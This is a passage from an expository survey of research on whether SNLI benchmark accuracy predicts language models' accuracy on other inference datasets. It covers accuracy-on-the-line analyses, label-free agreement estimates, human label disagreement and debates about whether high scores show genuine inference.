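The pattern also has clear exceptions. On images of tissue samples from a hospital that wasn't in the training data, models with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent. One possible reason, according to Miller and colleagues, is that images from one hospital resemble each other, so a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with near-copies of a few images made scores much more variable. HANS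 scores are unstable for a similar reason, because its examples are built from templates.

### When to expect a line

Miller and colleagues also analyzed a simple case in which the line follows from the mathematics. Each example *x* is a list of *d* numbers with a label *y* that is either 1 or −1. Given the label, *x* has a normal distribution with mean *yμ* and standard deviation *σ* in every direction. A linear classifier with weights *θ* predicts the sign of *θ* · *x*.

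1. On the original data, its accuracy is Φ(*θ* · *μ* / (*σ*|*θ*|)), so Φ⁻¹ of its accuracy is *θ* · *μ* / (*σ*|*θ*|).
2. On the new data, the mean is *αμ* + *βΔ* and the standard deviation is *γσ*. *Δ* is a random direction of length 1, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants.
3. Φ⁻¹ of the new accuracy is therefore (*α*/*γ*) times the old value, plus (*β*/(*γσ*)) · (*θ* · *Δ*/|*θ*|).
4. With many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed set of weights. The last term is then small, roughly in proportion to 1/√*d*, and every classifier ends up close to the same line with slope *α*/*γ*.

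With *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, for example, a classifier with 95 percent accuracy on the original data would get about 87.5 percent on the new data.

Step 4 works only if the shift is independent of the classifiers. If someone who knows the models chooses *Δ*, the last term can be large and differ from model to model. Pre-training can also break the assumption, because the additional data may contain information about *Δ*, which would put a model above the line. How the numbers vary together also matters. When the researchers added noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 photos to those photos, R² was 0.93. With ordinary unpatterned noise, it was 0.44.

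Neural networks that read sentences are far from this simple case, but it suggests which tests SNLI accuracy should predict best. A linear relationship between SNLI and MultiNLI accuracy is plausible because MultiNLI's sentences were not chosen to fool any model. Such a relationship is less likely for the other three tests. HANS targets a particular suspected weakness, the writers of Adversarial NLI's examples saw a model's answers, and TextFooler searches for a new change for each model and each sentence pair.

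### A line through five older models

None of Miller and colleagues' test sets involve language. The closest thing for SNLI is the experiment by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis with BERT-base and five older models. They did not fit a line, but their published scores are enough to calculate one. The table gives the accuracy that a least-squares line through the five older models predicts for BERT-base, on the ordinary percentage scale and with three labels throughout:

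| Training corpus | Test corpus | Predicted for BERT-base | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 67.6 | 75.5 | +7.9 |
| SNLI | SICK | 57.4 | 56.9 | −0.5 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 72.0 | 80.4 | +8.4 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.5 | 55.0 | +7.5 |

The probit scale changes the first two predictions only slightly, to 68.1 and 57.7.

Among models trained on SNLI, each additional point on SNLI is associated with 2.9 more points on MultiNLI (R² = 0.88). BERT-base scored 16.1 points higher on MultiNLI than the average older model. Its higher SNLI score accounts for about 8.2 of those points, or about half. The other 7.9 are its effective robustness, the part of the gain that its SNLI score doesn't predict.

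Five data points are very few, and BERT-base's SNLI score is outside their range. The usual 95 percent prediction interval for its MultiNLI score is 60.1 to 75.1, and the actual score of 75.5 is just above it. The SICK prediction was off by only half a point, but its interval is 51.8 to 63.0, so the close match is mostly luck.

The line also depends on which models it is fitted to. One of them, ESIM + ELMo, already uses a pre-trained language model. A line fitted to the other four predicts 65.4 percent on MultiNLI for BERT-base, which raises BERT-base's effective robustness to 10.1 points and puts ESIM + ELMo 3.0 points above the line. This is consistent with the idea that pre-training improves accuracy on new text by more than its gain on SNLI would predict, though the evidence comes from only two of the six models.

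A larger model, T5-3B, falls even further from the line through the five older models. Gupta and colleagues trained it on SNLI, where it scored 92.2 percent. For that score, the line predicts 72.8 percent on MultiNLI, but the model scored 88.9 percent.

The last row of the table shows how a line fitted to a handful of models can mislead. Among the five older models trained on MultiNLI, the two with the lowest MultiNLI scores, BiLSTM-max and HBMP, scored highest on SICK. The line therefore slopes downward and predicts that BERT-base will do worse than all five, but BERT-base did slightly better than all of them. With an R² of 0.37 from five points, the downward slope could easily be due to chance.

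### Larger models and more pre-training text

BERT-base differs from the older models in size, design and pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made it more robust. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, changed one of these at a time. They trained models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on the other corpus and on MedNLI, a medical inference corpus. They also tested them on HANS, which has two labels instead of the three used in the other corpora.

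Effective robustness is easiest to compare between models with exactly the same in-distribution accuracy, but such models are hard to find. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each model on subsets of the data of various sizes, measured its in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores each time, and interpolated between the results. They could then compare how BERT-large and a much smaller BERT would do on out-of-distribution text if both had, say, 80 percent in-distribution accuracy.

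The first comparison covered five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy, but size had almost no effect on average effective robustness in inference. A larger BERT does better on other corpora mainly because it does better on the one it trained on, so across model sizes, in-distribution accuracy is on average a good predictor of accuracy on other corpora.

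The second comparison used versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Here more text did raise average effective robustness in inference. Two models with the same SNLI score can therefore differ in how well they handle new text because one was pre-trained on more data. This is consistent with BERT-base's position above the line, since it was pre-trained on about 3.3 billion words.

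The result for size seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues, whose BERT-large beat BERT-base by about 10 points on HANS but by less than a point on SNLI. The two results may still be compatible. Liu and colleagues report an average over tests, which can hide a gain on one of them, and the average may not include HANS, which they describe as an additional diagnostic test. BERT-base and BERT-large may also lie on the same steep curve relating SNLI accuracy to HANS accuracy. If HANS accuracy starts to rise only at the top of the SNLI range, a small lead on SNLI would come with a large lead on HANS without any difference in effective robustness.

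Liu and colleagues warn that averages are a poor guide to individual tests. They also compared ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base with a version that phrases the task as a fill-in-the-blank sentence. This version improved average robustness only when there was little training data, and for inference the advantage disappeared at around 1,000 examples. It did not improve robustness when the model was trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI.

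Liu and colleagues found that BERT-base was not more robust for its accuracy when it had never trained on the benchmark, even though it could not have learned the benchmark's artifacts. They gave it the inference task without any training pairs, and it fell on or below the trend between accuracy and robustness for models trained on a few pairs with the same phrasing.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

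A line is of limited use if finding it requires labels for the new text, because someone with those labels can simply measure the model's accuracy. Baek and colleagues found a way around this for image models. Agreement is the share of examples on which two models give the same answer, and measuring it requires no correct labels. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks followed nearly the same one:

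| New test images | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue samples | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The last two rows are as useful as the others, because the low R² for agreement would warn a user not to trust the line. The method works like this:

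1. Train several models on the same data, and vary the length of training so that their accuracies spread out.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on held-out examples and on the new, unlabelled ones.
3. Apply the probit transform and fit a line to these agreements. If the fit is poor, stop.
4. Use the line to convert each model's known in-distribution accuracy into an estimate for the new examples.

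Fine-tuned language models are a harder case, because copies that start from the same pre-trained weights may make the same mistakes on new text. They then agree too often, and the method overestimates their accuracy. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tried three ways of making the copies differ. They trained GPT-2 and OPT models on MultiNLI and estimated their accuracy on SNLI:

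| How the fine-tuned copies differ | Mean error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights of the output layer | 11.7% |
| Order of the training pairs | 15.4% |
| Which 10 percent of the training pairs they see | 15.5% |

These errors are percentages of the true accuracy, so an error of 11.7 percent is about 9 percentage points for a model that scores 80 percent on SNLI. Random output layers gave the best result of the three, but it is not very precise. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, assuming that BERT-base would do as well on SNLI as on MultiNLI would have given an error of only 4.5 percent.

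The estimates were much better when Saxena and colleagues combined several pre-trained models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, each with random output layers. Two versions of the line method had mean errors of 2.1 and 2.9 percent on SNLI. Using the agreement between models as the accuracy estimate gave an error of 2.5 percent, so the line added little here. It was more useful in question answering, where accuracy on the new text fell further and agreement alone was off by more than 20 percent.

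All these language models fell on the same accuracy line, although their pre-training text differed. Saxena and colleagues point out that this contradicts the common view that pre-training data influences effective robustness. It also seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that more pre-training text improves robustness. One possible explanation is that the gain from more text is large at first and hard to see later, since the smallest of Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa models was pre-trained on only 10 million tokens, far fewer than any of these models.

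The experiment is encouraging for SNLI-trained BERT-base, but the evidence is indirect because it used newer models, trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI. Accuracy drops more in the other direction. Saxena and colleagues also caution against relying on agreement alone, since it may not track accuracy for every kind of new text.

### Does robustness on one test predict robustness on another?

If effective robustness were a general property of a model, a model that did better than expected on one new test should also do so on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI and measured its accuracy on eight inference datasets at many points during training.

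Accuracies on different tests tend to rise together during training because the model is learning the task. To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on each new test from in-distribution accuracy. The residual is the difference between actual and predicted accuracy at each point in training, and is close to what others call effective robustness. They then calculated the correlation between the residuals for two tests, which is a partial correlation. A positive value means that when the model exceeds its predicted accuracy on one test, it tends to do so on the other.

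The residuals for two tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, with no general pattern across models. Neither larger models nor a particular training corpus made the correlations more consistent. This fits the repeated MultiNLI runs of D'Amour and colleagues, in which most stress tests correlated only weakly with one another.

The evidence is limited because each result comes from three training runs, and measurements from neighbouring points in the same run are not independent. Models trained on 128 examples may also vary more than a BERT trained on half a million pairs. Still, these results do not support using one out-of-distribution test as a substitute for the rest.

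The scores themselves are also informative about SNLI accuracy. These are averages for the models trained on 128 SNLI examples. SciTail is a dataset based on science exam questions, and the last row is the correlation with the SNLI score across the seven models, calculated from the published averages:

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | SciTail | Adversarial NLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
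| OPT, 6.7 billion | 94.3 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 51.8 | 54.9 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 95.3 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 80.4 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 57.3 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Correlation with SNLI | | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

None of these scores is comparable with BERT-base's 91 percent, because Boglioni and colleagues removed all neutral pairs. With only two labels left, random guessing gets 50 percent, and a model can't lose points by confusing neutral with another label. The OLMo2 model's 90.6 percent therefore doesn't show that it matches BERT-base on SNLI, because its test was easier.

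In the table, SNLI accuracy predicts MultiNLI accuracy very well and HANS accuracy hardly at all. The correlation with MultiNLI is still 0.93 without OLMo2 13B, the weakest model, so that model alone doesn't explain it. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to pass the conventional 5 percent threshold, and only the correlation with MultiNLI does. One would expect this order from Miller and colleagues' analysis, in which the linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new data holds if the new data was chosen without regard to the models' weaknesses.

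Some rankings also reverse on HANS. The smallest OPT model scored 3.6 points higher than the smallest OLMo2 model on SNLI and 7.9 points higher on MultiNLI, but 10.4 points lower on HANS. The two families differ in their pre-training and design, so SNLI accuracy may still help compare models within one family. Among the four OPT models, the one with the highest SNLI score also scores highest on every other test in the table.

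### Weak and reversed trends

In language tasks, models that perform better in distribution generally also perform better out of distribution. The survey *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports this positive correlation for BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. BOSS covers five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three test sets from other sources. For inference, the training dataset is MultiNLI, according to another survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025).

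Even when scores on two tests are positively correlated, models with the same score on one can vary widely on the other, and the relation need not be linear. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, models trained to judge single sentences from film reviews were tested on whole reviews. Larger BERT models did better on the sentences but no better on the reviews, because their size did not help them handle longer text, so their effective robustness fell as their benchmark score rose.

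The trend can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets where models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on new data. In such cases, improving the benchmark score helps less and less on other data and eventually hurts. They also note that many researchers keep only the version of each model with the best in-distribution score, so they miss the reversal if the most robust versions score slightly lower.

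Choosing model versions by in-distribution score could affect some of the evidence on inference. Liu and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues both reported the versions with the best in-distribution score, at least for their main accuracy figures. Zhou and colleagues instead picked versions of BERT by their results on the target test and found gains of up to 7 points, which the usual choice can miss.

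Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, offer an explanation for reversals. A model trained on noisy data can learn to fit the noise using nuisance features, which have no real connection to the label. Its in-distribution accuracy can then rise while its accuracy on new data falls. Shortcuts make this more likely, because models tend to use them in place of the features that matter. The researchers prove that, in linear classifiers, fitting noise with nuisance features can cause large errors on new data.

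SNLI meets both conditions, since several percent of its training labels are probably wrong and many of its hypotheses give away the label. Still, the six models of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis show a clearly positive relation between SNLI and MultiNLI accuracy, as do the seven models above. A negative relation is more plausible on a test like SNLI-hard, where the clues are misleading, but even there BERT did better than older models with lower SNLI scores.

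### Models clustered near 91 percent

A trend across models from 86 to 90 percent doesn't necessarily help with a choice between two models at 90.5 and 91. Suppose accuracy on a new test rises by *a* points for each point on SNLI, and models scatter around this trend with standard deviation *s*. If the SNLI scores of a group of models have standard deviation *σ*, the share of the variation on the new test that SNLI explains is:

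R² = *a*²*σ*² / (*a*²*σ*² + *s*²)

For the five older models on MultiNLI, the slope *a* is 2.9, the standard deviation *σ* of the SNLI scores is 1.16 points, and the scatter *s* around the trend is about 1.25 points, which gives the R² of 0.88. The SNLI scores of Zhou and colleagues' ten copies of BERT-base had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. If the slope and scatter were the same for such copies, R² would be about 0.06, because their small differences on SNLI would explain little of the variation in their MultiNLI scores.

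The actual R² would probably be even lower, because the SNLI scores contain sampling noise and, on tests such as HANS, scores vary more between copies.

Stacey and Rei's BERT scored 90.59 percent on SNLI and 74.97 percent on MultiNLI's matched set, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's scored 90.4 and 75.5. A line fitted to the older models' scores predicts that Stacey and Rei's model would score about half a point higher on MultiNLI, but it scored about half a point lower. Both differences are within sampling error.

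The agreement method has the same difficulty. Fitting a line requires models with different in-distribution accuracies, so Saxena and colleagues varied the number of training epochs. A dozen fully trained copies of BERT-base, all near 91 percent, would give points too close together to determine the slope. Adding weaker versions would make it possible to fit a line, but that line would predict almost the same accuracy for all of the fully trained copies.

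The trend is most useful for comparing models whose SNLI scores differ widely. BERT-base scores about 78 percent on SNLI after training on 5,500 pairs and about 91 percent after training on the full training set, and the second version will very likely do better on MultiNLI. If two versions score 90.6 and 90.9 percent, their SNLI scores give almost no reason to prefer either.

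## The argument over whether a high score shows inference

Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT-base scored about 91 percent on SNLI and 59 percent on HANS. Researchers rarely dispute such results but disagree about what they mean. Some see the SNLI score as evidence that the model learned a real skill, and blame its failures elsewhere on gaps in the training data. Others reply that a score the model could have earned through shortcuts doesn't show which skill it learned. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman complains that researchers keep citing the failures of old or weak models as limits of the whole field.

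### From the score to the skill

The argument from a high score to an ability to infer needs at least four assumptions:

1. BERT-base gives the gold label for about 91 percent of SNLI pairs that it has never seen.
2. The gold labels are correct.
3. A model can't get so many labels right without working out how the two sentences relate in meaning.
4. A model that can do this for SNLI's captions can do it for other sentences.

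If all four hold, BERT-base can infer. Nobody disputes the score, but McCoy and colleagues reject the assumption that only inference could produce it, since a rule based on word overlap can also give many correct labels. Geirhos and colleagues made the same point about neural networks in general in 2020, arguing that a decision rule can do well on a standard benchmark and fail under harder conditions. Linzen's objection from the same year applies more to the step to other sentences. Bowman quotes his view that deep learning systems' behavior on data unlike their training data is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans".

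Defenders of held-out accuracy reply, with good reason, that nobody has shown that simple shortcuts can reach 91 percent on SNLI. Hypothesis-only models reach about 70 percent, and the word-counting classifier of 2015 reached 78. A score of 91 is therefore some evidence of inference, though not proof, since a combination of subtler shortcuts might still produce it.

These defenders give up the assumption that the skill carries over to all other sentences. They hold that a model learns to infer for the kinds of sentences it trains on, and that a failure elsewhere may mean only that the training data lacked something. Inoculation is meant to test whether this is the cause. Gupta and colleagues lean the same way when they ask why anyone should expect models trained on the popular corpora to be robust, given how many known flaws those corpora have.

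The MoNLI results don't fit neatly into either account. BERT's predictions there reflected which word is more general but didn't account for "not". This is more than a hypothesis-only shortcut but less than inference. "Can BERT infer?" may be a poor question if the model has learned only some parts of the skill.

### Can a model learn meaning from text?

Bender and Koller's objection would stand even if all four assumptions were true. They argue that language modelling can't lead to meaning because it uses only the form of language as training data. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relationship between language and something outside it. For example, a model can be trained on a great deal of text about dogs without ever encountering a dog. Bender and Koller thus reject a further assumption, that a model must understand sentence pairs to label them correctly.

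Bowman accepts the core claim under this definition but points out that it predicts little. A translation system might build a rich internal model of the world and use it to interpret every sentence. If it built that model from text alone, it would still have no access to meaning in this sense. The argument therefore doesn't predict how well a system will do on a task entirely in language, such as SNLI, and is compatible with a HANS score of either 91 or 59 percent.

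He also notes that the argument doesn't support a strong prediction about models fine-tuned to produce labels, such as BERT-base on SNLI. The labels carry some information about the world, because the workers who chose them knew what dogs and beaches are. But to the model they are only three more symbols, so it isn't obvious how much they help.

Bowman mostly objects to how others use the argument. He lists papers that cite it as if it were a finding about the behaviour of particular models. One cites it to motivate a new training technique, but the technique still trains the model on text alone, so it couldn't fix the problem Bender and Koller describe.

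### From a failure to "no inference"

The argument in the other direction also needs four assumptions:

1. BERT-base gets most of the non-entailment half of HANS wrong.
2. The test is fair: its labels are right, and the model had a chance to learn what it requires.
3. A model that could infer would not fail on these pairs.
4. Other neural language models have the same weakness.

The conclusion that such models don't infer assumes that the test is fair, and people who blame the training data reject that assumption. Lappin describes a grammar study that supports them. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", which require matching "holds" with "man". The models did worse than chance, and people generally did better.

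Lampinen (2024) noticed that the people in such experiments had received instructions but the models had not. He put two example sentences before each test sentence, and a 7-billion-parameter model then did at least as well as people. His models were also much larger than those tested earlier, so the examples may not fully explain the result.

Bowman's remarks on adversarial test sets suggest that a model able to infer could still fail one. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0 percent. The same is possible for people, because careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority and would score 0 percent on a test made only of those cases. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected sets are meaningless as measures of ability.

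That applies to Adversarial NLI and, for similar reasons, to accuracy after a TextFooler attack. It applies much less to HANS, because HANS doesn't consist of one model's errors. Still, failing on HANS supports only the conclusion that BERT-base often ignores grammar when the two sentences share all their words, not that it does no inference.

Bowman mainly objects to applying findings about one model to others. His clearest example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, in a way that made the models of the time answer wrongly but did not confuse people. The best of those models had an F1 score of 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. BERT-base later scored 87 and 64, and XLNet-base, a 2019 model, scored 89 and 69. Researchers nevertheless kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

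BERT itself then became the outdated example. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pre-trained models. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The choice of model can change the results a great deal. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers can analyse with much the same software, scored 96 percent.

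Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Anyone reporting BERT-base's result on HANS would then say that a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, far weaker than current systems, failed a test built around a suspected weakness of models like it. Bowman doesn't think successes need the same rule, because researchers usually make sure that a new generation of models can repeat the old one's successes.

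Gupta and colleagues share Bowman's view that BERT-base is an outdated baseline, though their newer models still had trouble with several challenge sets. Some of BERT's failures did carry over to its successors, although Bowman is right that this doesn't happen automatically.

### How often people agree with the gold labels

Both arguments assume that the labels are correct. In SNLI, individual workers chose the gold label 89.0 percent of the time, even though their own votes helped to decide it. BERT-base scores higher, at nearly 91 percent, but this doesn't show that it infers better than people do.

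Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, explain how a model can score higher than people. People report their own judgement, while a model can learn from the training set which answer people usually give. Suppose 60 percent of people would label a certain kind of pair neutral and 40 percent would label it entailment. If five of them vote, neutral wins 68 percent of the time. A sixth person answering for themselves would match the winning label about 54 percent of the time, while a model that always answers neutral would match it 68 percent of the time without being any better at inference.

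This matters only if people really do disagree, and don't just make careless mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the two possibilities on about 500 pairs from five corpora, including SNLI and MultiNLI:

1. Fifty people rated each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, the researchers had 39 ratings per pair on average.
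2. They set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is what careless errors around one true answer would produce. The other could combine several bell curves, as one would expect if people fall into camps.
3. They checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside.

For most pairs, one curve and several curves predicted the new ratings equally well. Where they differed, several curves nearly always did better. On those pairs, a second group of raters would split in much the same way as the first, so collecting more votes wouldn't reveal a single right answer. Bowman and Dahl cite the study for the estimate that about 20 percent of pairs are significantly ambiguous.

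In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of the most contested pairs in SNLI's development set, the 1,514 whose gold label had only three of the five votes. These pairs are part of their ChaosNLI dataset, which also covers two other corpora. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25 percent of these SNLI pairs. For example, one pair describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and its gold label is that this entails "A woman is listening to music", but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

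They then scored models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together, with three labels, on these pairs. For comparison, they had 100 more people label a sample of 200 pairs and took the majority answer:

| Correct label according to | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | Majority of 100 other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's gold label | 70.1 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| The new majority | 72.9 | 78.7 | 94.0 |

BERT-base scores only about 7 points below people on the gold labels, but 21 points below them on the better labels. The original five votes were too few to show how much people agree on these pairs, so the gold labels understated the gap by most of its size.

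These pairs make up about 15 percent of SNLI's development set but a much larger share of BERT's errors. Zhou and colleagues' BERT-base models, trained on the same two corpora, scored 91.2 percent on the whole set, which means about 866 errors. If they did as well on the contested pairs as the BERT-base model in the table, about 450 of those errors were on contested pairs, and their accuracy on the other 85 percent of the set was about 95 percent.

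The new labels also give a rough ceiling on accuracy. They overturn about 380 gold labels, so a model that always gave the majority opinion of 100 people would score at most about 96 percent on the development set, even if every other gold label were right. BERT-base still has real room to improve, but less than the 9 points between its score and 100 percent.

One point near 91 percent is about 98 pairs, so a model can gain a point just by handling contested pairs better. RoBERTa-large's lead of 4.8 points over BERT-base on the contested pairs adds about 0.7 points on the whole set. With labels from new people, the lead grew to almost 6 points, so RoBERTa-large was also better at predicting what most people would say. Its lead therefore doesn't have to come from copying the habits of SNLI's workers.

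Whether predicting people's judgments counts as inference depends on how inference is defined. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Inference corpora use a looser definition from Dagan and colleagues (2006), under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. Under this definition, learning how people judge such pairs is part of the task. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski accept this and argue that a model should therefore predict the full distribution of people's judgments, not just the most common label.

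BERT-base does this poorly. Nie and colleagues compared its probabilities *q* for the three labels with the shares *p* that people gave them, using the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = √(½ Σ_i *p_i* log(*p_i*/*m_i*) + ½ Σ_i *q_i* log(*q_i*/*m_i*)), where *m* = ½(*p* + *q*)

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. On the contested SNLI pairs, it averaged 0.23 for BERT-base, 0.38 for a baseline that gives every label the same probability, and 0.06 for a second group of people.

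### What a sound benchmark would need

Bowman and Dahl think that researchers can repair held-out testing and don't need to abandon it. They set out four criteria for a benchmark:

- **Validity:** a better score should be strong evidence of greater skill at the task. The test has to cover the full range of language in its domain, and contain so few artifacts that a model can't come close to human scores without the skill.
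- **Reliable labels:** the test should have no careless or unclear labels, and should deal sensibly with pairs on which people legitimately disagree.
- **Statistical power:** the test should be large or difficult enough to detect any difference that matters.
- **Social bias:** the benchmark should reveal harmful biases and shouldn't reward them.

SNLI does worst on validity. Bowman and Dahl cite it as an example of how ordinary crowdsourcing produces repetitive, easy cases. Its labels also fall short, because they allow only one correct answer for each pair, even when people are evenly split.

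The size of SNLI's test set is more defensible. Reliably detecting a one-point difference between two models near 91 percent takes about 13,000 pairs by the usual formula, if their errors are treated as independent. SNLI's 9,824 test pairs come close, and comparing the models' answers on each pair reduces the number needed. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would take over a million pairs. Bowman and Dahl estimate that even 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars.

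They don't regard adversarial test sets as a substitute. If a test contains only pairs that an older model got wrong, a new model can score well by making different errors rather than fewer, because the test leaves out the pairs that only the new model gets wrong. Such a test may also omit skills the older model already had.

They admit that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures the task it stands for. But any clear improvement on a valid benchmark should lead to a similar improvement on every other reasonable test of the same task and kind of text, which is a demanding condition. SNLI is made from photo captions, so a fall in accuracy on government reports wouldn't violate this condition. SNLI would fail to meet it if a model improved clearly on SNLI but not on another sound test made from photo captions.

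### Results from large language models

General-purpose language models can label SNLI pairs without training on SNLI, so one can compare them before and after they learn its labels. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned several such models on 10,000 SNLI pairs, less than 2 percent of the corpus. They tested them on SNLI, with three labels, and on eleven other test sets:

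| Model | SNLI | Six challenging sets | Five standard sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on SNLI | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, not fine-tuned | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned on SNLI | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised scores by 7 to 10 points on SNLI and lowered them by 5 to 11 points on the challenging sets. Some of GPT-4o-mini's drop could come from the choice of sets, since a set counted as challenging if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 percent on it. But Gemini's scores dropped more, even though they weren't used to choose the sets.

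This is the best evidence that part of an SNLI score above 90 percent comes from learning how SNLI's workers used the labels. If the gain had come only from better inference, accuracy on the harder sets shouldn't have fallen. The models in the last three fine-tuned rows are also within 0.2 points of one another on SNLI but up to 23 points apart on the challenging sets, so an SNLI score at this level is a poor guide to performance on those sets.

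In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral models without fine-tuning. Most did poorly without examples in the prompt and much better with even one. The researchers then read 40 MultiNLI answers from the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, that had been marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one case, the premise says that one could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis says that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people.

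On the contested SNLI pairs, however, Llama 3.1 405B did worse than BERT-base, although it is more than 3,000 times as large. It scored 64.6 percent against the gold labels and 67.3 percent against the new majority labels, each about 5.5 points below BERT-base. BERT-base had trained on more than 900,000 labelled pairs, which presumably taught it where crowd workers draw the line between neutral and the other labels. Its lead was about the same with labels from new people, so it seems to have learned habits that crowd workers share, not just those of SNLI's original workers.

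Madaan and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities came closer to the spread of human opinion as the models got larger and trained for longer. The remaining difference was still much greater than the difference between two groups of people.

In a 2026 paper, Lappin compares model and human inference directly. He concludes that language models do well on inference problems like those they trained on and worse on others, because they rely more on pattern recognition than on deeper reasoning. Besides the older BERT studies, he cites Sadat and Caragea's 2024 corpus of scientific text, on which experts had an F1 score of 89.3 and non-experts 79.8. The best fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, scored 77.2, and Llama 2 scored 51.8 with three examples in the prompt.

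These numbers don't fully support Lappin's conclusion. RoBERTa scored within 3 points of people without specialist training, so much of the gap between it and the experts could be due to a lack of computer science knowledge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and using it, BERT and RoBERTa to judge language models in 2026 is what Bowman warned against, although newer models could have the same weakness.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, looked for signs of how models arrive at a label. They used a language model to split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test pairs into simple statements. In one pair, a father and daughter ride a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". The statements from this hypothesis include that there are two people, both are men, they are cutting grass and they are doing it by hand.

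Each of six models labelled the whole pair, then judged each part that it considered a valid piece of the hypothesis. Its answers count as consistent if they follow these rules:

- If it answers entailment for the pair, it must answer entailment for every part.
- If it answers contradiction, it must answer contradiction for at least one part.
- If it answers neutral, it must answer neutral for at least one part and contradiction for none.

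The models had 12 labelled SNLI examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning, and they chose among three labels:

| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs | Consistency | Accuracy when the parts decide the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 81.9 |
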